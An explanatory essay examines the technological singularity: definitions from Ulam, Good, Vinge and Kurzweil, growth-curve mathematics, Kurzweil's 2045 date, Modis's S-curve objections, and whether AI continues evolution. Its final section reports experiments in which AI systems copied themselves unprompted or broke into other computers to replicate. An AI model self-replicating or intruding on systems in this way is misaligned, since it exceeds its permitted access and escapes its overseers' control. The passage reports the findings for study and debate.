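# The technological singularity: coming event or cultural myth?

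## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a predicted transition in which technology, above all machine intelligence, changes the world so fast that life afterwards little resembles life before. The idea grew out of remarks by mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s, and a science-fiction writer gave it its present name in the 1980s. It reached a wide public through *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the transition would come before the middle of this century. Some critics treat this claim as a forecast and try to test it. Others see the singularity as a religious idea expressed in terms of computers, according to *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), and it has been mocked as the "rapture of the nerds".

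The singularity may be a future event, a story people tell about where the world is going, or both. An event happens at some time, and people can check whether it did, so a forecast of one must be judged against measurements. A myth is a shared story that gives a group its place in history and a guide to action. Calling a story a myth does not imply that it is false.

Calling the singularity an event or a myth is not much use until someone says what it would consist of, and the literature is inconsistent about that. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, and the same author often uses several of them. Most of the confusion comes from four writers.

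### Ulam, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The earliest known use is in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of modern computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a single sentence paraphrased by Ulam, though Kurzweil presents it as a saying of von Neumann's. Kurzweil also finds exponential progress in it, but Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating", which fits several different curves.

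The sentence does not mention thinking machines. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in Fortune in 1955, von Neumann himself described a crisis caused by technology in general. He argued that industry had relied on expanding into more geographical and political space, which was now running out.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The usual word now is superintelligence, which means a mind, machine or otherwise, that is far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Alan Turing had warned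 in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's mechanism to a 1959 paper, written before the mechanism was called an intelligence explosion.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote the line often leave out this condition. Good nonetheless opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" about the later machines that other machines would design.

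Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, defined the singularity as a limit on what people can foresee. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is a short piece he published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history will reach a turn that nobody can see into, which he compared to "the knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole. Vinge was partly complaining as a novelist, because a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

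Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In his account, it required a greater-than-human intelligence, which might be a computer, a network that "wakes up", a person closely coupled to a machine, or a biologically improved human. Vinge thought von Neumann had still been considering normal progress, and he argued that such progress alone would only produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

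In a 1995 *Wired* piece, which Elon University has catalogued, Vinge described things as "completely unknowable beyond that point". His own essay sets a less strict limit on prediction, since in it he expects minds that communicate at very high bandwidth and that copy and merge parts of themselves.

Kurzweil changed the idea again, from a point to a period. He describes the singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid" and its impact so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He says that nothing becomes infinite. Mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", only growth so steep that it looks like a rupture to people who have not enhanced themselves. Those who merge with their technology would become smarter along with it and could keep up. Kurzweil finds life after the singularity hard, but not impossible, to describe,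 and he spends several hundred pages describing it. He introduces the book as "the story of the destiny of the human-machine civilization", so the most popular version of the idea combined forecast and story from the start.

### Dividing by zero, and three shapes of growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula that behaves well everywhere nearby breaks down. Kurzweil's example is the function 1/x at zero. The function equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. It grows past any number as x shrinks toward zero, and it has no value at zero itself.

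It need not involve infinity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, gave as a reason for choosing the word that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". A sharp corner in a graph would do. (Ulam's "essential singularity" is also a technical term, for something wilder than 1/x: in complex analysis, arbitrarily close to such a point, a function takes almost every value there is. Two mathematicians would have known this. Whether either of them meant it, nobody can tell from one sentence.)

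History can behave like 1/x only if x is the time remaining until some date. Most people who expect a singularity do not predict this specific kind of growth.

They usually predict exponential growth, which means growth by a constant percentage per period. Something that doubles every 10 years grows by about 7.2 percent a year. It is 1,024 times as large after a century and about a million times as large after two. It stays finite at every date, and there is no date at which it takes off. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve" where the trend turns explosive, but the position of the knee depends on how one draws the vertical axis. If one rescales the axis to fit the latest value, the curve of any century looks just like the curve of the century before. Kurzweil also argues that the growth rate of information technology itself rises exponentially. This "double exponential" is far steeper,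 but it is also finite at every date.

Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes 10 years, the next 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never gets past 20. Infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. If the quantity starts at 1, the formula is

$$X(t) = \frac{20}{20 - t}$$

which is 1/x again, with x as the time left (and multiplied by 20). This is hyperbolic growth: the percentage rate rises with the size of the thing that is growing. At the start the rate is 5 percent a year, less than in the exponential example. When the quantity has doubled the rate is 10 percent, and when it has doubled again, 20 percent. The 1,024-fold increase that took a century of exponential growth is complete about a week before the twentieth year ends.

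Sandberg discusses a general rule that covers both cases. Let knowledge X grow at the rate

$$X' = gX^{\varphi}$$

where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. With φ equal to 1, growth is exponential. With φ even slightly above 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date (in the halving example φ is 2). Some economists rule out values above 1 for exactly this reason, since infinite knowledge is absurd. Sandberg replies that a model can describe the present well and simply stop applying before the bad date arrives, which seems right; nobody asks of a growth model that it hold forever.

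The remaining shape is the S-curve, or logistic curve. Growth depends on both the size already reached, X, and the room left under a ceiling K, so that X′ = r(K − X)X, where r is a constant. While X is small, the room left hardly changes and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling and then slows. Growth in physical quantities presumably has to slow eventually, even in a civilization that spreads through space. Sandberg notes that the volume it can reach grows only with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows a cube. Knowledge might have no such ceiling, or a very distant one.

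In the table, all three start at 1 and have the same first doubling, to within a fraction of a percent. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4 | no value | 4.0 |
| 50 | 32 | – | 31 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 506 |
| 150 | 32,768 | – | 970 |

The hyperbolic column is easy to recognize early, but the other two are much harder to tell apart. After 50 years they differ by 3 percent, less than the error in most historical data, so an observer at that date could fit either curve, and the two would give very different forecasts. By year 100 one is about twice the other, and the S-curve has just begun to slow.

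People have both used the word "singularity" too loosely and taken it too literally. Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. Sandberg describes critics who wrongly assume that the prediction must involve a real infinity and dismiss it as unphysical. An infinity in a formula normally means that the formula has been applied outside the range where it works. The pattern of growth would have to change before that point, perhaps through a transformation, a crisis or an uneventful levelling off.

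Walsh also quibbles that exponential growth depends on the scale used to measure it. On a logarithmic scale, an exponential curve becomes a straight line, which looks like steady progress. This problem is more serious for intelligence than for transistors or people, which can be counted and so have a fairly natural scale. It is not obvious what one more unit of intelligence would be. Hyperbolic growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale, since its logarithm still goes to infinity on the same date.

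### Black holes

Eden traces the term to black holes and not to mathematics. This is at best half right. The term does get its drama from black holes, but Vinge named both analogies when he explained his choice, and Ulam's phrase was that of a mathematician.

A black hole forms when matter collapses under its own gravity. The gravitational singularity is at its centre, where the equations of general relativity give an infinite density. The event horizon is a surface surrounding the centre at some distance, and nothing that crosses it, including light, can return. Vinge's line in *Omni* was about the centre, but Kurzweil and Eden mostly have the horizon in mind when they explain why people cannot see past the singularity.

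The centre of a black hole is the better analogy. Infinite density there probably means that general relativity no longer applies and physicists need another theory, which is close to what Vinge meant when he wrote of models that must be discarded. Unlike the growth curve 1/x, a breakdown of theory does not imply speed, and the rules could change slowly.

The event horizon is a weaker analogy. It hides things because no signal gets out, but people receive no signals from next week either, and they still forecast it from regularities they trust. If the singularity blocks prediction, it must be because those regularities fail or because the actors will be far cleverer than the forecasters. An event horizon is also a sharp boundary that an outsider never sees past, whereas people move into the future, and someone in 2040 will see further than someone in 2000 did. The singularity may not have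 a sharp boundary, either. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours from a "soft takeoff" over years, in which even the beginning and the end might be matters of debate. He listed Kurzweil's book under the soft kind.

### How the senses come apart

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided ideas about the singularity into three schools, accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, which correspond roughly to the views of Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. People who hold one view often hold the others, and they can easily treat evidence for one as support for all three, although the views do not imply one another.

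Sandberg describes a model, "linear takeover", in which superintelligence arrives without any acceleration. If human ability stays at 100 while machine ability starts at 10 and rises by 2 points a year (illustrative numbers), machines match humans after 45 years and take only ten years to go from 90 to 110. If people barely notice differences among things much less intelligent than themselves, they will see almost no progress for decades and then a sudden leap, even though the pace never changed. Walsh forecasts something similar. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years of 2016 but doubted that improvement would run away, because humans might have to program much of it painstakingly themselves.

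Technological change has already accelerated while remaining predictable. Walsh notes that Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, has held reasonably well since 1975. By 2015 that meant about twenty doublings, or roughly a million-fold growth, which engineers could plan around. In its strong form, the accelerating-change school that Yudkowsky describes holds that technological change follows smooth curves, which make forecasting possible.

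Prediction could also fail without a superhuman mind. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said he understood von Neumann to mean progress so advanced that the situation becomes unknowable, which he thought "not quite the same thing" as his own idea. One of the nine meanings on Sandberg's list is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's picture, because it places the singularity at the midpoint of an S-curve, when change stops speeding up and begins to slow.

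Some writers have tried to combine these meanings into one definition. Eden proposes that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and David Thorstad (2024) describes a hypothesis in which self-improving machines lead to accelerating growth and then to a fundamental discontinuity in human history. These definitions reasonably describe what many people now mean, but they fit the history badly. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention superintelligence, and Kurzweil allows a discontinuity only as it would appear to unenhanced humans. Eden also reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank the coming step above the many earlier ones in cosmic evolution. People who work on AI alignment have largely stopped using the word, according to the explainer site AISafety.info. This confusion is no doubt part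 of the reason.

This confusion matters to anyone who wants to test the singularity as an event. If the 2040s turned out much as Kurzweil described them four decades earlier, with machines far beyond human intelligence arriving on a smooth curve, his forecast would have succeeded. That success would count against Vinge's forecast, which held that people could not foresee what would happen after such machines arrived.

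## Kurzweil's argument for a singularity in 2045

Kurzweil places the singularity at the end of a smooth curve, so he can calculate a date for it. His calculation of 2045 takes up about a page of *The Singularity Is Near* and uses only a few numbers. The argument around it is much larger and starts with the Big Bang.

### Six epochs

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs by what carries information. In the first, physics and chemistry, atoms and molecules carry it. Carbon matters most, because it forms bonds in four directions and so can build complicated three-dimensional structures. The second epoch is biology, in which DNA records the designs that have survived. In the third, DNA builds animals with brains, which pick up patterns through the senses and store them in nerve cells. The fourth is technology. Humans can imagine a change to the world and have thumbs that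 let them carry it out, so information moves into tools, writing and eventually computers.

Kurzweil places the last two epochs in the future. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with technology, and the singularity begins. In the sixth, "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads from Earth and rearranges matter and energy to do as much computing as physics allows. The book's *Epilogue* (2005) puts the limit for the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. How soon intelligence reaches that limit depends on the speed of light, which Kurzweil thought it might be possible to get around.

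He calls the mechanism that links the epochs indirection: evolution creates a capability and then uses it to produce the next stage. Genes never designed a wheel. They built brains, and brains designed it. Each stage also brought a faster way of trying things out. A genetic change needs at least a generation to prove itself, while a person can think of a better axe and drop the idea within a minute. In Kurzweil's own comparison, the most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, whereas the capacity of computers was doubling roughly every year. (He concedes that neither quantity alone determines intelligence.)

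The argument for 2045 depends on the acceleration continuing, whether or not biologists would count all of Kurzweil's epochs as evolution. Indirection, in which each stage uses the capabilities created by the one before, cannot guarantee continued acceleration by itself. The scheme covers only three past transitions (chemistry to life, life to brains, and brains to technology), and anyone looking back from the fourth epoch was bound to find that they led there.

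### The argument in six steps

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's name for the claim that evolutionary processes, technology included, speed up because each stage builds on the products of the last. Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. Each stage of evolution, biological or technological, builds on the products of earlier stages.
2. So the pace of change rises. The rate of "paradigm shift", at which people replace one basic technical approach with another, doubles every decade.
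3. Information technology improves faster still. What a given sum buys doubles about every year, and the doubling time is shrinking.
4. Cheap hardware and research on the brain together produce machines with human-level intelligence by 2029.
5. Those machines can read and change their own designs, so they improve themselves, faster each time.
6. So a singularity arrives about 2045.

The second step does not follow from the first alone. Each generation inherits better tools, but the remaining problems may also be harder, and the pace of progress depends on which effect is larger. Kurzweil supports the second step partly with data, above all a chart of milestones, and partly with a feedback loop in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Computing, for example, grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s into an industry with more than a trillion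 dollars in yearly revenue.

The second step is about how often a basic approach changes and the third is about the price of a calculation, and neither implies the other.

The fourth step needs software as well as hardware. In 2005 scientists had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and Kurzweil said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs this reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and points out that he never compares the growth in understanding of the brain with the growth of hardware, or measures it in years. So even if every premise about brain scanning was right, the software might have come decades after the machines to run it.

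In the fifth step, Kurzweil answers the objection that change must stop accelerating once people can no longer keep up with it. He argues that machines could keep up. Scientists who thought a million times faster than today's would do a century of work in an hour (a million hours is 114 years).

### Fifteen thousand years of progress

The best-known number in the book comes from the second step. Kurzweil writes that people will witness "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" during the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of progress in 2000. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, quotes a version that omits the 2000 rate.

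Anyone can check the sum. Let the rate of progress be 1 in the year 2000 and double every ten years. The total for the century is the area under the curve:

$$\int_0^{100} 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{10}-1\right) \approx 14{,}760$$

That makes about 15,000 years, and Kurzweil's figure is a third higher. He seems to have counted each decade at the speed it reaches at its end, with ten years at speed 2, ten at speed 4, and so on up to ten at speed 1,024, which adds up to 20,460. The same shortcut reproduces two of his other numbers. It makes the twentieth century worth 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, compared with 14.4 using the smooth sum. It also fits the first hundred years' worth of new progress into exactly 25 calendar years, compared with 30.

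The error does little harm, since the ratio between the two centuries is 1,024 either way. A bigger problem is that nobody has defined what counts as a year of progress at the rate of 2000, so no observation could show whether a century contained 500, 15,000 or 20,000 of them.

### The curve behind the date

The third step concerns something measurable, and Kurzweil gives it a mathematical form in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help people learn how to build better ones. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth.

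To get a steeper curve he adds N, the resources that people put into computing, and assumes that N also grows exponentially. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to N times V. The solution is

$$W = W_0 \exp\left(\frac{c_1c_2c_3}{c_4}\,e^{c_4t}\right)$$

where W₀ and the c's are constants. This is the double exponential, with one exponential in the exponent of another, and the whole of the second layer comes from N. Spending on computers can outgrow the economy for decades, but once it makes up a large part of the economy it can grow only about as fast as the economy does. The second layer then becomes much gentler.

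The appendix also covers hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil derives this mathematical singularity but rejects it, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data look to him like a double exponential.

Nobody has a measure of W, so the data bear only on V. Kurzweil fits a curve to the machines of the twentieth century. In calculations per second, $1,000 buys

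$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,\times\,(20.40/6.00)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

By this formula, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and that of the whole human race in about 2049.

### Where 2045 comes from

The book's third chapter arrives at a slightly different date by simpler steps, which AI Impacts traces page by page.

Kurzweil's argument starts with his estimate that 10¹⁶ calculations per second are enough to reproduce what the brain's regions do. Simulating every connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹, which he gets by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals per second through each connection, and 1,000 calculations per signal. The chapter uses the lower number, which comes to 10²⁶ calculations per second for all human brains together, assuming ten billion people.

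Kurzweil predicts that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, up from more than $100 billion when he wrote. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers bought in a single year would together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to the capacity of all human brains combined.

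Kurzweil says that this is not yet a profound enough expansion of intelligence to count as the singularity. He expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, when a year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and "for that reason" he sets the date at 2045.

The figure of a billion is just a trillion dollars divided by a thousand dollars, not a considered threshold. AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold surplus should cause a disruption that parity would not, and suggests that the figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should have happened. It also notes that the calculation counts only the computers made in a year instead of all the computers in use, though this probably changes little.

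The date also has little to do with what the singularity is supposed to be. In a question-and-answer page for the book, Kurzweil describes machines that redesign themselves faster and faster until unenhanced people can no longer follow, and says that this point "will mark the Singularity". When asked when this will happen, he gives 2045 and the billionfold figure. His calculation doesn't include self-redesign, the fifth step of the argument, so removing that step would not change the date.

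The growth rates do not fit together well, either. Going from 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. Kurzweil says that special-purpose chips and borrowed time on other people's machines might raise the first figure to 10²⁰, but that still requires a doubling every eight months. The date therefore depends on double-exponential growth, since a steady yearly doubling would not reach 10²⁶ until the 2050s or 2060s. Even the appendix formula, which includes the double exponential, falls short in 2045, giving a year's output of roughly 24 million times that of all human brains.

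### What the 2024 book kept

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the six epochs and still predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity around 2045. "So we have kept on schedule", he writes. However, several of the claims behind those dates have changed.

The law of accelerating returns has become narrower. In 2005 it covered evolution in general. The 2024 introduction states it for information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. The route to human-level AI has changed too. Where the earlier book relied on scanning the brain and copying its methods region by region, Kurzweil now credits new algorithms and very large collections of data, and argues that neural networks trained on them are re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. This rescues the fourth step from the objection about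 brain research, since the software came by another road. (By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had also reached 2029, though how his dated predictions have fared is a larger subject.)

Kurzweil now describes the singularity mainly as people connecting their brains to computers in the cloud, which he says will expand their minds "many millions-fold by 2045", about a thousandth of his earlier figure of a billion. In 2005 he said technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", but he now says people entered the steepening in the early 2020s. Such a shift is to be expected, because the knee's location depends on where the observer stands.

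The most useful new material is about prices. After inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. That is a doubling every sixteen months, a figure Kurzweil also gives, and it is slower than the third step requires. A doubling every year would have produced a 262,000-fold gain over those eighteen years. The formula in the appendix predicted about 220,000-fold, roughly twenty times the actual gain.

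The doubling time may still have shrunk over the longer run. Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959. Taking out the growth since 2005 leaves an average doubling time of about twenty months for the earlier period. A fall from twenty months to sixteen is some acceleration, but far less than the fall from two years to one that he described in 2005, and such figures depend on which machines are chosen as the start and end points.

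Kurzweil's data series ends in 2023. If the same rate has held since, a dollar in 2026 buys about 50,000 times as much computing as it did in 2005. If that amount had doubled every year, a dollar would buy about two million times as much.

The table shows how much the difference matters. The last column starts with the appendix formula's value for 2005, which is multiplied by 11,200 to reach 2023 and then doubled every sixteen months. A different starting machine would shift those dates by a few years.

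| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 2005 book, main text | 2005 book, appendix formula | Sixteen-month doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ (one brain) | about 2020 | 2023 | about 2029 |
| 10¹⁷ (a year's new computers equal all brains) | early 2030s | 2026 | about 2033 |
| 10²⁶ (a year's new computers equal a billion times all brains) | mid-2040s | 2049 | about 2073 |

A slower pace delays the nearer thresholds only slightly, because they are only a few doublings away. If Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's capacity is right, the new computers built each year could match all human brains from some time in the 2030s. His higher estimate, a thousand times larger, would add about thirteen years. The billionfold threshold is delayed by almost three decades. With doubling every sixteen months and spending at a trillion dollars, the new computers of 2045 would have about 500 times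 the capacity of all human brains. More spending would raise that figure only in proportion.

So with his own data, Kurzweil's method no longer gives 2045. But the threshold of a billion was arbitrary, so missing it is little evidence about whether something drastic will have happened by then. Adding five hundred times the computing capacity of the human race every year would be drastic enough, provided that software makes good use of it.

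### The S-curve objection

Kurzweil's argument extends a trend by twenty years or more, and many people first object that such trends level off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) tries to say when this will happen. He argues that all natural growth follows S-curves, including that of rabbits in a fenced field, epidemics, rumors and sales of new products, and that an apparent exponential is only the early part of an S-curve.

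When the exponential is higher than the S-curve by a fraction d, the S-curve has reached d/(1 + d) of its ceiling. It has therefore reached 10 percent of its ceiling when the gap is 11 percent, 13 percent when the gap is 15 percent, and half when the gap is 100 percent. (Modis describes the gap as a fraction of the final ceiling, but his numbers are right only if it is a fraction of the S-curve's current height.) He judges that nobody could still confuse the two curves at a gap of 15 percent, when the ceiling is a little over seven times the current level.

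This gives a minimum for the growth still to come while the curves look alike. To rule out a singularity he also needs a maximum, which he bases on three cases and a rule of thumb. Total US oil production followed an exponential well until 1951. If one places the "knee" of that curve in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses, production had by then reached 7 percent of its eventual ceiling. World population was at 8 percent of its ceiling in the middle of the nineteenth century, and the number of transistors on a chip was at about 12 percent when he wrote. The rule of thumb comes from "infant mortality." A seedling below a tenth of the tree's final height can still be eaten by a rabbit, and a growth process below a tenth of its final size cannot seriously affect society. So a trend that has begun to transform society, as Kurzweil says computing has, can have at most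 fourteenfold growth left.

Modis applies this to any variable that is supposed to contribute to a singularity, but it has already failed for the most important one, the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil thought in 2005 that technology was reaching the knee, and computing power per dollar has since grown 800 times more than fourteenfold growth would allow. The rule of thumb was the weak part, because a technology's effect on people depends on what it can do, and a computer can run a payroll with a billionth of the power that physics permits.

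Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's statistics is stronger. Kurzweil concluded that US output was growing exponentially because the data correlated highly with an exponential curve, but two quite different curves can correlate almost perfectly. Using a stricter measure of fit, Modis found that an S-curve matched the same data three times better. The S-curve has an extra adjustable constant, which improves its fit, but probably not enough to explain a threefold difference.

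### Curves on top of curves

Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but he argues that another then takes over, as transistors did when engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further. In his account, each new S-curve starts near the top of the last and goes higher, so together they produce continued exponential growth. The price trend for computing goes back at least to the electromechanical calculators of the 1880s, long before the transistor. In 2005 he expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow the flat silicon chip. In 2024 he still described the transistor's successor as a future technology.

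He also accepts an overall ceiling but thinks it is too far away to matter. The *Epilogue* estimates that a one-kilogram computer could perform 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat, which is 10¹⁶ times what $1,000 must buy for his singularity. It also quotes Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named: "No exponential is forever . . . but we can delay 'forever.'"

Modis answers that a series of S-curves together forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The stable chemical elements were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and the Italian railways spread in three waves, and each series fits this pattern. Waves last longest in the middle of the larger curve and are short near either end, so he uses their length to estimate how far along the curve a technology is. If products last only 0.3 times as long as they did at their peak, the technology behind them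 is about 87 percent exhausted. He applied this method to versions of Microsoft Windows, with Windows XP as the longest-lived, and expected that line of growth to end by the late 2020s.

New technologies are replacing old ones ever sooner, which Kurzweil takes as a sign of acceleration and Modis as a sign of exhaustion. The height of the waves can settle the question, because each wave should add less than the one before if the envelope is levelling off. So far, each doubling of the computing power a dollar buys has added as much as all the earlier doublings together. The length of the waves cannot settle it, because on Modis's own account they are also this short when the envelope is 13 percent complete.

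The elements and the railways also had ceilings that one could roughly guess from the start, since both the number of stable elements and the space in Italy are limited. The envelope argument shows that computing must have a ceiling, but not that this ceiling is lower than the physical limits Kurzweil already accepts. Engineering problems and a lack of money may well stop growth before it reaches those limits.

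Modis also wrote that the internet rush was over. He said that use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, that use in the European Union would not rise much above 67 percent, and that use in the rest of the world would rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years. American use has since passed 90 percent. In 2024, Kurzweil wrote that social media and smartphones connected a majority of the world's population, which would be impossible if only a third of people outside America and Europe were online.

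Modis expected about a decade of slow growth and then a new S-curve, especially in Africa, China and India. But if a new curve can start whenever the old one levels off, his forecast becomes hard to tell apart from Kurzweil's. Internet use is also far easier to forecast than the price of computing, because it is a percentage and everyone could see in advance that it could not exceed 100, yet Modis still put its limit too low.

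## Whether technology continues biological evolution

When Kurzweil calls the singularity the next step in evolution, he means it literally, whereas some people who say this mean only that it will be important. His view gives him a reason to expect the price of computing to keep falling. If computers are the latest stage of a process that has been speeding up for billions of years, a slowdown in the next few decades would be surprising. But if they are just products, the trend is little more than a century old and could end as other trends have.

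### Two definitions of evolution

Kurzweil defines evolution as "a process of creating patterns of increasing order". This definition does not require reproduction, so atoms evolve when they join into molecules, and axes and computer chips evolve when people improve them. Kurzweil can therefore treat all six of his epochs as one process. On this definition, the singularity continues evolution as long as it produces more order.

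Biologists use a narrower definition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a population whose members differ from one another, reproduce, and have offspring that resemble them. If some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves, the population evolves by natural selection. Stars do not evolve in this sense, because they have no offspring that inherit their traits. Evolution in this sense also does not require order to increase. The mitochondrion, which supplies a cell with energy, descends from a free-living bacterium and has lost most of its genome, and biologists count that loss as evolution just as they do the growth of the human brain.

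Technology loosely meets the biologist's definition of evolution. Tools and customs vary, people copy some and drop others, and learners pass on what they have copied. But natural selection only fits a population to its current conditions. It need not make anything more intelligent or speed up change, so even if technology does evolve in this sense, no forecast for 2045 follows. Kurzweil's definition doesn't include acceleration either, so he has to add it from his data.

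### Major transitions

Biologists have an idea that comes close to a "next step". In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed that a handful of events in the history of life, which they called major transitions, had changed how evolution itself works. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they defined these transitions mainly as changes in how organisms store and transmit information. They also noticed that things which could once reproduce alone could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger unit.

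The last of the eight transitions on their list was the step from primate societies to human societies with language. Critics objected that it did not belong with the others, because language changed how information passes between people but did not fuse them into a larger organism that reproduces as one. Many biologists have since kept only the test about larger units. Others favor a broader idea, which *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* applies to nervous systems. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* reports that Szathmáry's later list of seven still ends with language. The table therefore uses both tests, along with the ordinary definition of evolution.

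| Case | Evolves in the biologist's sense | Reproduces only as part of a larger unit | Passes on information in a new way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mitochondria | yes | yes | no |
| Human language | loosely | no | yes |
| Domesticated maize | yes | no, though it needs farmers | no |
| AI model that helps train its successor | loosely | no | arguably |
| Person with a brain implant | the person does, the implant does not | no | not yet |

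Mitochondria are the model case of separate organisms becoming one. Their bacterial ancestors came to live inside another single-celled organism. Both partners had been able to live alone, but now neither reproduces unless the whole cell does.

Maize comes closer than one might expect. It hardly spreads unless people sow it, because its kernels stay on the cob inside a husk. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as human control over reproduction, and maize is about as domesticated as a plant can be. But farmers can have children without maize, and the two do not produce joint offspring.

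An AI model that helps train its successor resembles a parent. The new model may learn from text that the old one wrote, and engineers try many variants and keep those that perform best. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, also compares training a single network to natural selection. The network's random starting values provide a large amount of variation, and training strengthens the patterns that reduce its errors. But this happens only once, and no new variation follows.

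Biological evolution requires reproduction, which current AI systems lack. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that recursive self-improvement is not replication, and that computers cannot succeed humans by evolution until they copy themselves with no human help. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes current models as persisting "without descent". Developers retrain a model and keep the improvements, which resembles the inheritance of acquired traits.

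The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls AI's evolution domesticated, since people choose the benchmarks and control which systems get copied. Szathmáry is more worried. His paper with Müller and Steels, *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people keep that control, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry thinks they overstate how near the ecosystem scenarios are. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behavior and so may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to copy themselves.

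They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this self-copying. Identical copies also do not evolve. To evolve, the copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and those differences would have to affect how widely the copies spread. Software could meet these few conditions faster than any organism, so Boudry's description fits the present better than the future.

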